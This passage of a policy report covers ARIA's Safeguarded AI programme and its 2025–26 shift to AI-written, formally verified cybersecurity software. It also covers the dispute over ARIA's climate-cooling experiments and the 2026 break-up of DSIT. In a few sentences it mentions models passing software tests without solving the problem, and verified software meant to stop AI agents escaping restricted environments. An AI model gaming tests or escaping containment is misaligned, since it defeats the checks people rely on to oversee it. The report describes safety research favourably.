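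The ideas did not depend on ARIA. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* had authors at seven US and British universities, Bengio's institute in Montreal, several nonprofits and the AI company xAI. It cites related research agendas from 2020 onwards by researchers including Russell and his Berkeley colleague Sanjit Seshia. Omohundro and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a proposal for provably safe AI in 2023, before ARIA had launched any programmes. DARPA had already funded formal verification through its HACMS programme. The neglected part was a large, coordinated attempt to apply such methods to AI systems that act in the physical world.

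Other funding has since arrived. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is an independent nonprofit founded in 2026 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, by the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. They want AI systems to have safety properties that researchers can analyse before deployment. This would resemble the shift to modern cryptography, which replaced codes that people kept breaking and patching. They also plan working demonstrations.

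RESI is good evidence that private institutions will now support research on guarantees. But it appeared two years after Dalrymple's thesis, so it cannot show that anyone would have paid for his programme in 2024. ARIA may have helped make the subject respectable.

The Alignment Project, a British-led fund for AI safety research, is a weaker comparison. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reported in 2026 that the fund had grown from £15m to about £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI. Companies and philanthropists will therefore help pay for AI safety research, but this fund covers alignment research in general and is less than half the size of ARIA's budget for a single approach.

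ARIA's claim is therefore more convincing for the programme's size and coordination than for the research itself. Mathematicians would probably have continued much of the TA1 theory in smaller projects. The original TA2 most clearly needed a funder like ARIA, because few others would have offered £18m to a secretive laboratory that did not yet exist.

If a government cut ARIA's funding, researchers working on modelling languages and proof checkers could apply to ordinary research councils, since their work is useful outside AI safety. The TA3 teams would have fewer options, because their projects depended on tools that the rest of the programme had not yet built.

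## How Safeguarded AI changed course in 2025 and 2026

Between autumn 2025 and May 2026, ARIA cancelled one of the three parts of Safeguarded AI, rebuilt another and changed the programme's director. The programme kept its name and its £59m. Its practical work moved from power grids and supply chains to software security, and its staff stopped counting on governments and AI companies to adopt the gatekeeper.

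### What ARIA stopped and what it started

ARIA ran the competition for original TA2 in two phases. In the first, teams had three and a half months to write full proposals, according to ARIA's programme funding page. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a notice on a grant-listing website, advertised the £18m second phase on 27 June 2025. ARIA also accepted shortened proposals until 17 August from teams that had missed the earlier deadline.

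Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple concluded that he would probably choose nobody. He described what happened next in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025. It had not occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so late. But when he mentioned his doubts to Nora Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and Ilan Gur, then chief executive, approved the decision on a call.

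In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of TA3, which would have paid for more work on physical systems such as electricity grids. It let the first-phase teams finish their projects and considered extending a few.

| Date | Decision | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June 2025 | ARIA advertises the second phase of original TA2 | £18m for one organisation |
| 28 November 2025 | ARIA publishes its account of stopping the selection | The £18m goes to TA1 |
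| Early 2026 | ARIA drops the second phase of TA3 | First-phase contracts continue |
| By 30 April 2026 | Ammann succeeds Dalrymple as programme director | No change to TA1 contracts or funding |
| May 2026 | ARIA publishes a new thesis and a call for cybersecurity proposals | £20m |
| By 2 December 2026 | ARIA announces eight cybersecurity projects | £22m |

ARIA renumbered the technical areas in the new thesis. The new TA2, which contains the cybersecurity projects, developed from the old TA3 and has little to do with the laboratory that ARIA cancelled.

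The published figures add up to more than the programme's £59m budget. The original plan gave TA1 about £22m, and the £18m from original TA2 would bring that to £40m. Another £6.4m was for the first phases of original TA2 and TA3. With £22m for cybersecurity, the total is about £68.5m, which is £9.5m over budget. ARIA has probably spent less than it planned on some of the earlier work, since several of those figures were upper limits, but it still gives the total as £59m.

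More awards may follow. Innovate UK Business Connect advertised another cybersecurity round with a cut-off of 31 October 2026 and decisions on 30 November. ARIA was still accepting applications in early December.

### Who directs the programme now

Ammann had worked on Safeguarded AI since before its launch. She had previously founded Principles of Intelligence, an organisation that brought AI researchers together with neuroscientists and physicists. Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. ARIA presented the handover as the normal result of limited terms. ARIA's *Our team* dates the first directors' arrival to October 2023, so Dalrymple had led the programme for about two and a half years.

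In June 2026 ARIA's programme page listed Ammann as programme director. On 2 December the page listed no director. The team consisted of Dalrymple, two support staff and Agustín Martínez Suñé, a formal verification researcher. Martínez Suñé was now science and technology lead, the role Ammann had held before her promotion.

Other parts of ARIA's website suggest that Ammann had not left. On 24 November ARIA's *Funding* still named her as the director responsible for the open cybersecurity call. On 2 December ARIA's *Opportunity seeds*, which covers small grants outside the main programmes, still had a section called "Nora's portfolio".

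Ammann was therefore most likely still in charge in late November, and ARIA has not named a successor on any of these pages. Her absence from the team list could mean that she had left, that she was on leave or that someone had edited the page carelessly. If she has left, Safeguarded AI will need its third director in a year, with about 12 months of the programme remaining.

Neither team list includes Yoshua Bengio, the Scientific Director. He was due to work mainly on the two areas that ARIA has since cancelled or rebuilt.

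### AI improved faster than the plan allowed for

Dalrymple cancelled the original TA2 mainly because he thought AI companies would soon supply most of what the new laboratory was supposed to develop. He said in November 2025 that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He cited a graph of data from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities.

METR records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then estimates the length of task at which a given AI model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had been doubling roughly every seven months for six years and had reached about an hour for the best model.

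METR revised the measure in January 2026, and Ammann linked to the new version in the revised thesis. She also cited a newer test by the research group Epoch AI, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help. Epoch AI estimated the work would have taken human engineers two to 17 weeks. One success on a long task is a lower standard than succeeding half the time, so this result does not extend METR's graph. The result still makes Dalrymple's forecast look sound, because by 2026 a general-purpose model could do software work he had expected to need a specialist laboratory.

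However, the forecast covers only part of what ARIA gave up. Better commercial models do not replace a secure non-profit laboratory with its own board. ARIA now depends on AI companies for the machine learning it once wanted to keep under independent control.

### Two assumptions that ARIA abandoned

ARIA gave a different reason for dropping the second phase of TA3. It had assumed that companies might not offer open access to high-risk "dual-use" AI, meaning AI that can do serious harm as well as good. By early 2026 it considered that assumption false.

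ARIA did not explain the connection in detail, but its reasoning was probably as follows. If AI companies had decided that their most capable models were too dangerous to sell as chatbots, an electricity company that wanted help from such a model would have needed a safer way to use it, such as a gatekeeper that released only controllers with valid proofs. If the electricity company can buy access to the model directly, it has less reason to pay for the gatekeeper.

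This argument is stronger for ordinary businesses than for the industries TA3 was studying. A grid operator still needs good evidence before letting an AI system control the grid, even if such systems are easy to obtain. "Falsified" is also a strong word for a prediction about company policy, since a company can release one model and hold back the next.

In the revised thesis, Ammann abandoned a more important assumption. The original plan was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. She wrote that "timely international consensus" on this had become less likely, and decided to focus on making society more resilient to AI instead. She referred readers to the November interview for an explanation of the changes, but in it Dalrymple discussed the pace of AI and did not mention international agreement. ARIA has therefore given much better evidence for cancelling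 the laboratory than for abandoning the gatekeeper plan.

### Software that comes with a proof

The programme's new technical aim is to let large groups of AI agents write software, and models of other systems, with proofs that a computer can check. For software, the process has four steps:

1. People and AI agents write a specification of what the software must and must not do.
2. AI agents write the software and a proof that it meets the specification.
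3. As in the gatekeeper design, a small program checks the proof.
4. A separate team of hackers attacks the finished software, looking for dangers that the specification missed.

Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that decides which data may enter a network. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for some connections that used to run over dedicated wires, which leaves them open to attack.

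A firewall also shows why the specification matters so much. If engineers require only that the firewall never lets in data from an address that is not on an approved list, a firewall that blocks everything meets the requirement, and the AI could prove it. The engineers must also require that data from approved addresses gets through. Even then, an attacker might forge an approved address, and the proof would offer no protection unless the specification covered forged addresses.

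ARIA argued in its call for cybersecurity proposals that software is an especially good subject for proofs. An attacker who can only send data to a computer has to find an input that makes the code do something its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify every permitted behaviour and prove that the code never goes beyond it, no such input exists. Focusing on software greatly reduces the problem that critics had found with the original plan, because a program is much easier to describe exactly than a human body or an economy.

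The argument does not cover attacks that trick employees into revealing passwords, compromise suppliers or exploit physical signals from the hardware. ARIA estimated that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would not prevent most of that cost.

TA1, which received the £18m from the cancelled laboratory, is building the tools. Existing proof software was designed for a few human experts who work on text files. Ammann wants something closer to a shared database that lets many AI agents explore different proofs at once and can reject any new entry that lacks a valid proof. Other TA1 teams are working on ways for people to check specifications, for instance by showing them unexpected cases that a specification would allow. As AI takes over more of the proofs, people's mistakes in the specifications will account for a larger share of the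 remaining risk.

Dalrymple also wants AI companies to use the open-source tools to train their models. Models that learn by passing software tests sometimes find ways to pass without solving the problem, and a proof is much harder to cheat because it has to cover every case. He called this a win-win because better models would make the tools more useful. This arrangement would also mean a public safety programme was helping AI companies make their models more capable. ARIA had planned to keep most of the original TA2 secret because of a similar concern.

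### The precedent: HACMS

ARIA's main evidence that verified software can resist real attackers is Fisher's DARPA programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. According to Chemistry World, it was later named DARPA's most influential programme of the decade.

HACMS teams built verified software for vehicles, including a helicopter that could fly with or without a pilot. One component was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. Its developers had proved that it kept programs apart, so hackers who took over a helicopter's camera software, for example, should not have been able to reach the flight controls through it. The verified parts withstood repeated attacks.

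Few companies followed because such proofs take so much work. Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or fewer than two lines per person per working day. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Widely used operating systems have millions of lines of code and change every week.

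HACMS shows that the method can work when skilled people spend years on a small, critical piece of software. ARIA is betting that AI can reduce the labour enough to make the method practical for much larger systems.

### Can AI write the proofs?

A 2025 test that ARIA cited covered 12,504 specifications. General-purpose AI models had to write a program for each one and prove that it was correct. The success rate depended on the programming language:

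| Language | Tasks with a correct program and proof |
| --- | --- |
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

The models received ready-made specifications, so the test does not show whether they can write good ones. Systems on the scale of seL4 also need many proofs that depend on each other, which is harder than solving thousands of separate problems.

The best 2026 example that Ammann gave involved real software. In a letter inviting applications, SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, she described work on zlib, a program for compressing files that almost every computer contains. The organisation that develops the Lean proof language used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean and prove this property for every file *x*:

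*decompress(compress(x)) = x*

In other words, compressing and then decompressing a file always returns it unchanged. An AI without special training in proofs had verified a useful program that people had previously only tested.

The result is less complete as a security guarantee. It applies to the new Lean version, not to the copies of zlib already in use. The equation also covers only files that the program itself has compressed. An attacker would probably send a malformed file, and the equation does not specify what should happen then. Lean prevents many common memory errors anyway, but a full security proof would have to cover further requirements.

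AI has also made such proofs more urgent. ARIA noted that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. But Ammann pointed out that they also have to install each fix on old systems that people cannot easily switch off, and attackers can exploit the flaw until they do.

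Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a blog post from outside ARIA, concluded more cautiously that better AI could remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to formal verification. The results so far fit that view. AI has become good at finding proofs, but people still have to decide what the software should do and persuade users to replace what they already have.

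### The eight cybersecurity projects

ARIA originally planned to fund three to six "blue teams", which build and verify software, and one "red team", which attacks it. By December 2026 it had announced eight projects worth £22m.

One of the projects' targets is software for containing AI agents. A proof could show that an agent cannot escape the restricted environment it runs in, provided the hardware works as specified and nobody gives the agent another way out. This is the closest of all the new work to the programme's original purpose, because the containment should hold whether or not the agent is trustworthy.

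Another target is code that runs on millions of Android devices. Verifying one widely used component could protect everyone whose phone contains it, but only if the companies that maintain Android software adopt the verified version. ARIA said it would judge applicants partly on their ability to get their work adopted.

In the call, ARIA also suggested protecting critical infrastructure networks, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers. A flaw in a proof checker could make every proof that relies on it worthless.

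The teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and prove for six weeks, the red team attacks for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA planned for the projects to run from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027, enough time for about eight cycles. It expected a team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to £1.6m over eight cycles. That is more than half of an average award, so a large part of the funding will pay for AI to search for proofs.

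Short cycles let ARIA change targets as AI improves, but they also make it tempting to choose something a team can finish in six weeks. The red team's independence therefore matters, and ARIA will not let the same organisation both build and attack.

### What the programme has produced

The programme began funding research in mid-2024 and has so far produced mostly theory and early models. ARIA funded 22 teams for the theoretical part of TA1. By 24 September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of their projects as closed, without indicating whether each had finished or ARIA had stopped it.

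The theory teams were supposed to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the programme's modelling languages. In May 2026 Ammann still described this as an aim of the programme. The teams have produced smaller results. In April 2026, for example, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of the theory projects, published a paper on Lyapunov functions, which are formulas that engineers use to prove that a system will settle into a stable state. They studied how to combine proofs about the parts of a system into a proof about the whole, as a model of a national grid would require.

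Galois, an American formal methods company, is working with two partners on Metron, a benchmark that will measure how well AI can reason about code and show where it fails. The money came from Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that then contained Safeguarded AI.

The best-documented pilot is in the pharmaceutical industry. HASH, a start-up, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and identified where AI could help. It is now working with companies to test its ideas. At the University of Oxford, Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker set out to provide guarantees for AI that manages business processes. The university said they would use PRISM, a tool for calculating the probability of different outcomes in a model.

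ARIA has not reported that any TA3 team has put an AI controller with a proved safety bound into service. Dalrymple had hoped for such a demonstration in at least one industry, and the first-phase teams were only meant to prepare for it. Because ARIA dropped the second phase, the programme will probably end without one. The cybersecurity projects may produce working systems sooner, but they had been running for only about three months by December 2026.

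### A sensible adaptation?

Several facts support ARIA's description of the change as a response to faster AI progress. Dalrymple had strong evidence that general models were improving quickly, and later results on software and proofs supported his judgement. He cancelled the part of the programme he had designed himself, which is rarely easy for a research leader. ARIA also honoured the contracts it had signed.

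Four people at ARIA were able to stop the competition in a few conversations, and they moved the money to work they considered more useful. An ordinary funder might well have completed the competition because it had promised to. The decision is the best example so far of a programme director using the freedom that ARIA's founders wanted.

The decision came late, though. METR published its findings on AI's rapid progress in March 2025, three months before ARIA opened the £18m competition. Applicants spent part of the summer and autumn preparing for a competition that ARIA then cancelled. Dalrymple also realised that he was allowed to stop only after a question from the chief technology officer, which suggests that even ARIA's directors sometimes need encouragement to use their freedom.

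### Drift towards the government's priorities?

The programme's new focus suits the government. Ministers had already renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reported new money for cyber defence that October and quoted a minister who said Britain could not afford to rely entirely on foreign technology. In December the government promoted British AI companies as a way to strengthen defence and cut costs (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). ARIA similarly says its eight projects will build "durable UK capability".

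The dates weaken this explanation. ARIA chose cybersecurity in early 2026 and published its call in May, five months before the Chancellor's package. The government and ARIA may each have been reacting to AI's growing ability to find flaws in software. The emphasis on economic benefits is also not new, as Dalrymple was already looking for applications worth billions of pounds in his original thesis.

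Fisher's appointment is at least as good an explanation for the choice of cybersecurity. *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* (Lewin, 2025) reported the appointment on 19 November 2025, nine days before ARIA published the interview in which Dalrymple mentioned that HACMS had been the work of ARIA's incoming chief executive. Fisher was then running a cybersecurity initiative at RAND, an American research organisation, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. Gur approved the cancellation of original TA2 before Fisher arrived, so she can't have ordered it, but a programme director looking for a new application would have known that she would understand cybersecurity.

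ARIA's published accounts of the changes mention no ministers. Dalrymple named only ARIA staff when he described how they cancelled the original TA2, and ARIA presented the later decisions as its own. This is reasonable evidence that ministers did not order the change, but it comes from the agency itself, and the public has no right to see ARIA's internal papers. Ministers had no need to intervene, because the programme was already moving in a direction they liked. The change therefore shows that ARIA's staff could redirect £18m on their own authority, but not what would have happened if ministers had objected.

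### A retreat from the original safety goal?

The case that ARIA has retreated is stronger, because Ammann stated part of it herself. Under her thesis, AI companies would release their models in the usual way, not behind gatekeepers, and ARIA would help protect the systems those models might attack. That would reduce the damage from some AI accidents and attacks, but it would do little about an AI that persuades people to act for it or causes harm through unverified systems.

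ARIA has also moved Safeguarded AI out of Mathematics for Safe AI and into a research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The move fits the change in what ARIA expects the mathematics to do, though it may only be an administrative regrouping, since the new area also includes a £49.8m programme on secure interactions between AI agents.

The new plan partly answers Zac Hatfield-Dodds's charge of "vaporware", because it should produce working software that outsiders can attack. But ARIA has also conceded much of his argument about closed, well-understood systems by choosing one of the fields where specifications are easiest to write.

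The retreat is only partial. Software that reliably contains AI agents would be valuable for safety even if no government ever required a gatekeeper. Ammann still wants to extend the tools to power grids, medical devices and scientific models, and TA1 is designing its languages to describe uncertain physical systems as well as code.

She has left open whether ARIA will invite another round of applications in 2027, which might extend beyond cybersecurity. But the programme is due to end that December, so a team that won money for a power-grid project in mid-2027 would have about six months to model the grid, prove that a controller was safe and persuade an operator to try it. A serious return to the original goal would almost certainly need a new programme.

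## The dispute over ARIA's climate-cooling research

Exploring Climate Cooling, a £56.8m ARIA programme researching whether people could ever safely cool the planet, became the agency's biggest public controversy in 2025. Ministers had several reasons to be uncomfortable with it, whereas they had no reason to object when Safeguarded AI turned to cybersecurity.

### What ARIA is paying for

Much of the programme concerns solar radiation modification (SRM), which means reflecting more sunlight back into space. One proposed method is to release fine particles high in the atmosphere. Another, called marine cloud brightening, is to spray seawater into clouds to make them whiter. Neither would remove the carbon dioxide that causes warming.

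Mark Symes, an electrochemist from the University of Glasgow, directs the programme. He received 120 proposals, according to The Debrief, and ARIA announced 21 projects in May 2025. SRM360, a website about this research, put the awards at £45m and called the programme the world's largest single source of funding for the field. *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) reported 22 projects by April 2026. Most teams use computer models or laboratories, observe natural events such as volcanic eruptions, or study who should make decisions about the technology. Five plan outdoor experiments.

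### Why small experiments alarmed people

The experiments are far too small to affect the climate. In one, drones would put an electric charge on a patch of fog about the size of a football field. But Carbon Brief's *How the UK is and is not studying solar geoengineering* explains that scientists had done little field research on SRM before. Even a small test therefore looked like a step towards using SRM.

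A petition to ban geoengineering, signed by more than 160,000 people, led to a debate among MPs on 23 June 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Westminster Hall* (2025), a copy of the official record, shows that the Liberal Democrat Roz Savage opened the debate by warning that SRM could disrupt monsoons and cause "termination shock", a sudden jump in temperature if a country cooled the planet for years and then stopped. Both are dangers of large-scale SRM, and ARIA's experiments could not cause them.

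Other critics had a better argument against the research itself, that it would distract governments from cutting emissions. *Exploring Climate Cooling Programme*, an encyclopaedia article, quotes the climate scientists Michael Mann and Raymond Pierrehumbert calling the research a "dangerous distraction". Peter Frumhoff, a science adviser at the Woodwell Climate Research Center, told The Debrief that he would oppose outdoor experiments funded by any country that was not seriously reducing its own emissions. The campaign organisation ETC Group (2026) accused ARIA of making dangerous technologies seem normal.

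Research that ARIA funded has since given the critics some support. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, officials and campaigners played governments and other parties negotiating over SRM. They did not agree on rules in any of them. Players representing states exploited the unclear boundary between research and use to protect their own experiments. ARIA concluded that the world needs more independent evidence, but a critic could equally conclude that research programmes are hard to contain.

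Some of the opposition rested on false beliefs. One Labour MP said constituents regularly wrote to him about "chemtrails", the theory that the white trails behind aircraft contain secret chemicals. On its website, ARIA denies having funded a project with the acronym SATAN, which other people had devised before the programme began.

The petition is also a poor measure of hostility to ARIA. It opened in December 2024, more than four months before ARIA announced its projects, and its organisers wanted to ban removing carbon dioxide from the air as well as SRM. The signatures average about 250 per constituency, which is unlikely to worry many MPs.

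### A committee that can speak but cannot stop a project

ARIA will fund an outdoor experiment only if it releases nothing toxic and its effects either disappear within 24 hours or are fully reversible. According to ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, each team must consult local people and publish an independent environmental and legal assessment. If local support is too weak, ARIA puts the experiment on hold.

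The plan then goes to an oversight committee, which ARIA set up in late 2024. Its co-chairs are Piers Forster, a climate scientist at the University of Leeds, and Jessica Seddon, who works on environmental governance at Yale. The committee recommends whether to fund the experiment, but ARIA's chief executive decides. ARIA publishes the committee's letter and the chief executive's reply before the experiment starts. Members may criticise the decision in public at any time.

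At the Commons hearing in September 2025, Allison Gardner asked whether the committee could say "Stop". "They don't," replied Ilan Gur, then chief executive. "That is very important." He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a veto would narrow what ARIA could fund, the same objection he had to a veto for the board's ethics committee. Gardner said that people who work on AI ethics usually want a clear go or no-go decision, but she accepted that he had explained his choice.

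Gur's answer also makes sense as a defence against political pressure, although he did not present it that way. If the committee had a veto, anyone who wanted to end the research could focus on persuading its members. The drawback is that ARIA can overrule the people who check its work, and it also chose them.

He also said ARIA had published the programme's proposals and contracts so that anyone worried about toxic chemicals could check them. This was unusually open for ARIA, which is exempt from freedom of information law and had been slow to release details of other climate research. Such openness also takes staff time, and Gur admitted that the programme would need more resources and attention than ARIA had expected.

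### The committee's first recommendation

The committee's first decision concerned an experiment in northern Canada, where two organisations working with the University of Cambridge wanted to pump seawater onto Arctic ice in winter. The water freezes and thickens the ice, which may then last longer in summer.

In its letter of 9 December 2025, the Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval with conditions. Local Inuit communities had been consulted, but the committee wanted ARIA to make its "best effort" to obtain consent from two larger bodies, the Inuit Circumpolar Council and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami. If these bodies had not consented by the planned start date, ARIA could consider postponing the work.

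The committee's reason was that the teams hoped to do much more than a small test. One of them, Real Ice, says its mission is to "prove and scale" ways of preserving Arctic ice. ARIA says it does not fund research to help anyone deploy these technologies, but it can't control what its researchers do with the results.

Gur released the money nine days later. In his reply, which ARIA published as *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), he required an independent check that the teams had followed the law and respected Indigenous rights. He was satisfied that the two communities where the experiment would take place had consented. He told staff to use their "very best efforts" to consult the larger Inuit bodies before work started, but he treated those bodies' consent as something to build over time and did not mention postponing the experiment. It began in January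 2026.

The committee obtained extra checks and a public record of its concerns, but Gur did not adopt its most demanding suggestion. If the committee had held a veto, it could have required the larger bodies' consent before work started.

### What ministers did

In April 2025 Sammy Wilson, a Democratic Unionist MP, asked the Energy Secretary, Ed Miliband, about £50m of public money and a supposed plan to put black dust on clouds. Miliband's answer, the first ministerial response, did not defend ARIA. He said this was "like conspiracy theories gone mad", according to *Dimming the Sun* (Swayne, 2025). Wilson was wrong about the dust but right about the money. Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had been telling worried constituents that the whole story was nonsense.

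ARIA's sponsor department did more to defend its independence. Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, told MPs in September that the Science Secretary, Peter Kyle, had given an "extremely robust defence of ARIA's independence", but did not say what Kyle had said or to whom. Kyle's junior minister, Feryal Clark, made the clearest published statement on 6 May, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). She wrote that ARIA had "unique operational freedoms", including over its choice of projects, and that the government supported its work in "critical areas like this". She added that the government was not in favour of using SRM.

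This became the standard answer. The energy department used a version of it on 21 May in its reply to the UK Parliament petition *Make all forms of 'geo-engineering' affecting the environment illegal*, and did not offer to intervene. In July an MP wanted the Science Secretary to talk to ARIA about a public consultation before any outdoor trials. Clark's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Geoengineering* (2025), again called ARIA independent. Another minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated Clark's May wording in October, after Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle. Narayan was still describing ARIA as independent on 22 May 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2026).

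Clark based her answer on the non-binding framework agreement. When a member of the public asked who had given permission for the experiments, ARIA instead cited section 2 of the Act, which lets it fund research.

Ministers could probably have stopped the programme by attaching a condition to ARIA's next grant, but they are not known to have tried. The opposition parties did not press them very hard either. Nick Timothy, who spoke for the Conservatives in the June debate, called SRM "hare-brained" but thought ARIA was funding only a theoretical study. ARIA had announced five outdoor experiments the month before. He asked the government to promise not to support SRM, which ministers could do by rejecting the use of the technology, as they already had, while leaving the research alone. Pippa Heylings, for the Liberal Democrats, thought the money could have been better spent but opposed a complete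 ban on geoengineering.

The Arctic experiment is better evidence of ARIA's independence than these answers. The Commons Environmental Audit Committee's *Antarctica* (2025), a notice from September, reported that the government opposed polar geoengineering. Three months later, ARIA approved an ice-thickening experiment in the Canadian Arctic, and ministers let it go ahead. The committee's inquiry was about Antarctica, though, so the government's statement did not directly cover Canada.

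A government could still restrict the research without singling out ARIA, for example by passing a general law against outdoor experiments. Mathiesen (2025) reports in *UK ‘not in favor’ of dimming the sun* that in November 2025 the Leader of the House of Commons said the government was not in favour of SRM but left open a debate on regulating it.

### What happened to the five experiments

Gardner said at the September hearing that ARIA's geoengineering project had met a backlash and "eventually had to be brought down". This was wrong. Neither witness corrected her at the time, but a witness later had a footnote added to the published transcript to say that none of the programme's projects had closed.

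Later evidence supports the footnote. In August 2026 ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* still listed five outdoor experiments, the same number as in May 2025.

| Experiment | Place | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thickening sea ice | Northern Canada | Began in January; first year of testing complete by June |
| Brightening clouds with seawater | Great Barrier Reef, Australia | Continues an earlier Australian project; more outdoor work planned |
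| Brightening clouds with seawater (REFLECT) | UK | No outdoor test before 2028, and only with further funding |
| Charging fog droplets | UK | Equipment tests and monitoring due in winter 2026; experiment possible in winter 2027 |
| Exposing mineral dust in a sealed container at high altitude | UK or abroad | Choosing a site; the team will bring all the dust back |

The programme was still running in November 2026, with Symes in charge and its £56.8m budget intact. A second petition, *Ban atmospheric geoengineering in UK*, had attracted only about 40,000 signatures on the UK Parliament website by May. Officials replied to it in April, saying the government supported responsible, independent research.

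However, ARIA's independence has not yet been tested by an outdoor experiment in Britain. The only outdoor experiment it had funded by June was in the Canadian Arctic, far from British voters. A British one could face opposition from neighbours and the local MP. REFLECT is the most exposed project because its outdoor stage needs more money as well as local support, and ARIA could let that stage lapse by not funding it. The University of Manchester team plans to work in an indoor cloud chamber first, according to SRM360's *REFLECT*, so the outdoor stage's late date is not itself a sign of retreat.

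### A test that Safeguarded AI has not faced

No comparable public campaign has formed against Safeguarded AI, so ministers' silence about that programme could mean that they respect ARIA's independence or only that they have had no reason to intervene. The climate programme gave them a reason, because it brought them petitions, hostile questions and press attention. SRM360's *UK Parliament Debates a Petition on Making Geoengineering Illegal* counts more than 300 articles in 34 countries. Ministers still left the choice of projects to ARIA. Clifford called the episode a "crucial test" that the agency and the government had passed together, and the evidence up to 2026 mostly supports him.

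Ministers could easily defend the climate research, however, by supporting the experiments while opposing the technology. The government had no plans to cool the planet, so it lost nothing if the results were discouraging. But the government wants to use AI widely, so ministers would have a policy of their own to protect if an ARIA team showed that an AI system they had already bought could not meet a basic safety specification.

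## A new prime minister, an abolished department and a chair's resignation in 2026

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 without a general election, so Labour stayed in power. The next day his government announced the break-up of DSIT, whose ministers had repeatedly told Parliament that ARIA was independent. ARIA passed to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Seven weeks later Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, resigned over a new job at the AI company Anthropic. Neither the break-up nor the resignation began as an attempt to change ARIA's research, but together they left ARIA under new ministers who had a new chair to appoint.

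### Where DSIT's work went

Burnham divided DSIT's work between three ministries. Science and innovation joined business and trade in BIST, digital services went to the culture department, and AI policy went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reported that the idea began inside the Cabinet Office before Burnham's team approved it.

Jonathan Reynolds became Secretary of State at BIST. He had run the business and trade department from July 2024 to September 2025, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*, but that job did not include responsibility for ARIA. Under him, Chris McDonald, the science minister, is responsible for ARIA and also has a post at the health department. Kanishka Narayan, formerly a junior minister at DSIT, became minister for AI. He attends cabinet and has posts in both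 the Cabinet Office and BIST.

ARIA's sponsoring ministry is therefore no longer the main ministry for AI policy. This could protect Safeguarded AI, because the Cabinet Office would need Reynolds's help to put a condition on ARIA's grant if the programme's researchers embarrassed the government over an AI system. But it also means the ministers with the strongest interest in AI safety do not control the budget that pays for the research. Narayan's joint post reduces this separation.

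The break-up had a mixed reception. One peer called it a "phenomenal waste of time". In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop argued that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation in 2023. She warned that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new IT, salary changes and lost productivity. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, saw some merit in spreading technology policy across government but feared that important issues would slip down the agenda.

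Details of DSIT's breakup took weeks to emerge. Markson's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reports that by early August the press had a list of where the department's teams would go, but ministers had not confirmed it. Onwurah asked three secretaries of state to reply by 21 August. They replied on 8 September, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026).

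A week later her committee questioned six witnesses about the abolition. They included Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government and Alicia Greated of the Campaign for Science and Engineering. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) listed AI policy and the consequences for UKRI as likely topics, but did not mention ARIA. Such a small agency may struggle to get ministers to renew their predecessors' promises during a reorganisation.

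### What the move left fixed

ARIA's legal position did not change in July. Reynolds took over the powers that Liz Kendall, the last Science Secretary, had held under the ARIA Act. The same limits applied, including the bar on dissolving ARIA by regulations before February 2032. ARIA contracts with researchers in its own name, so the change of ministry did not affect those contracts.

The promises outside the Act are less secure. The non-binding framework agreement is between ARIA and a department that no longer exists. Reynolds can follow it, and nothing suggests he has refused to. But BIST does not appear to have published a replacement.

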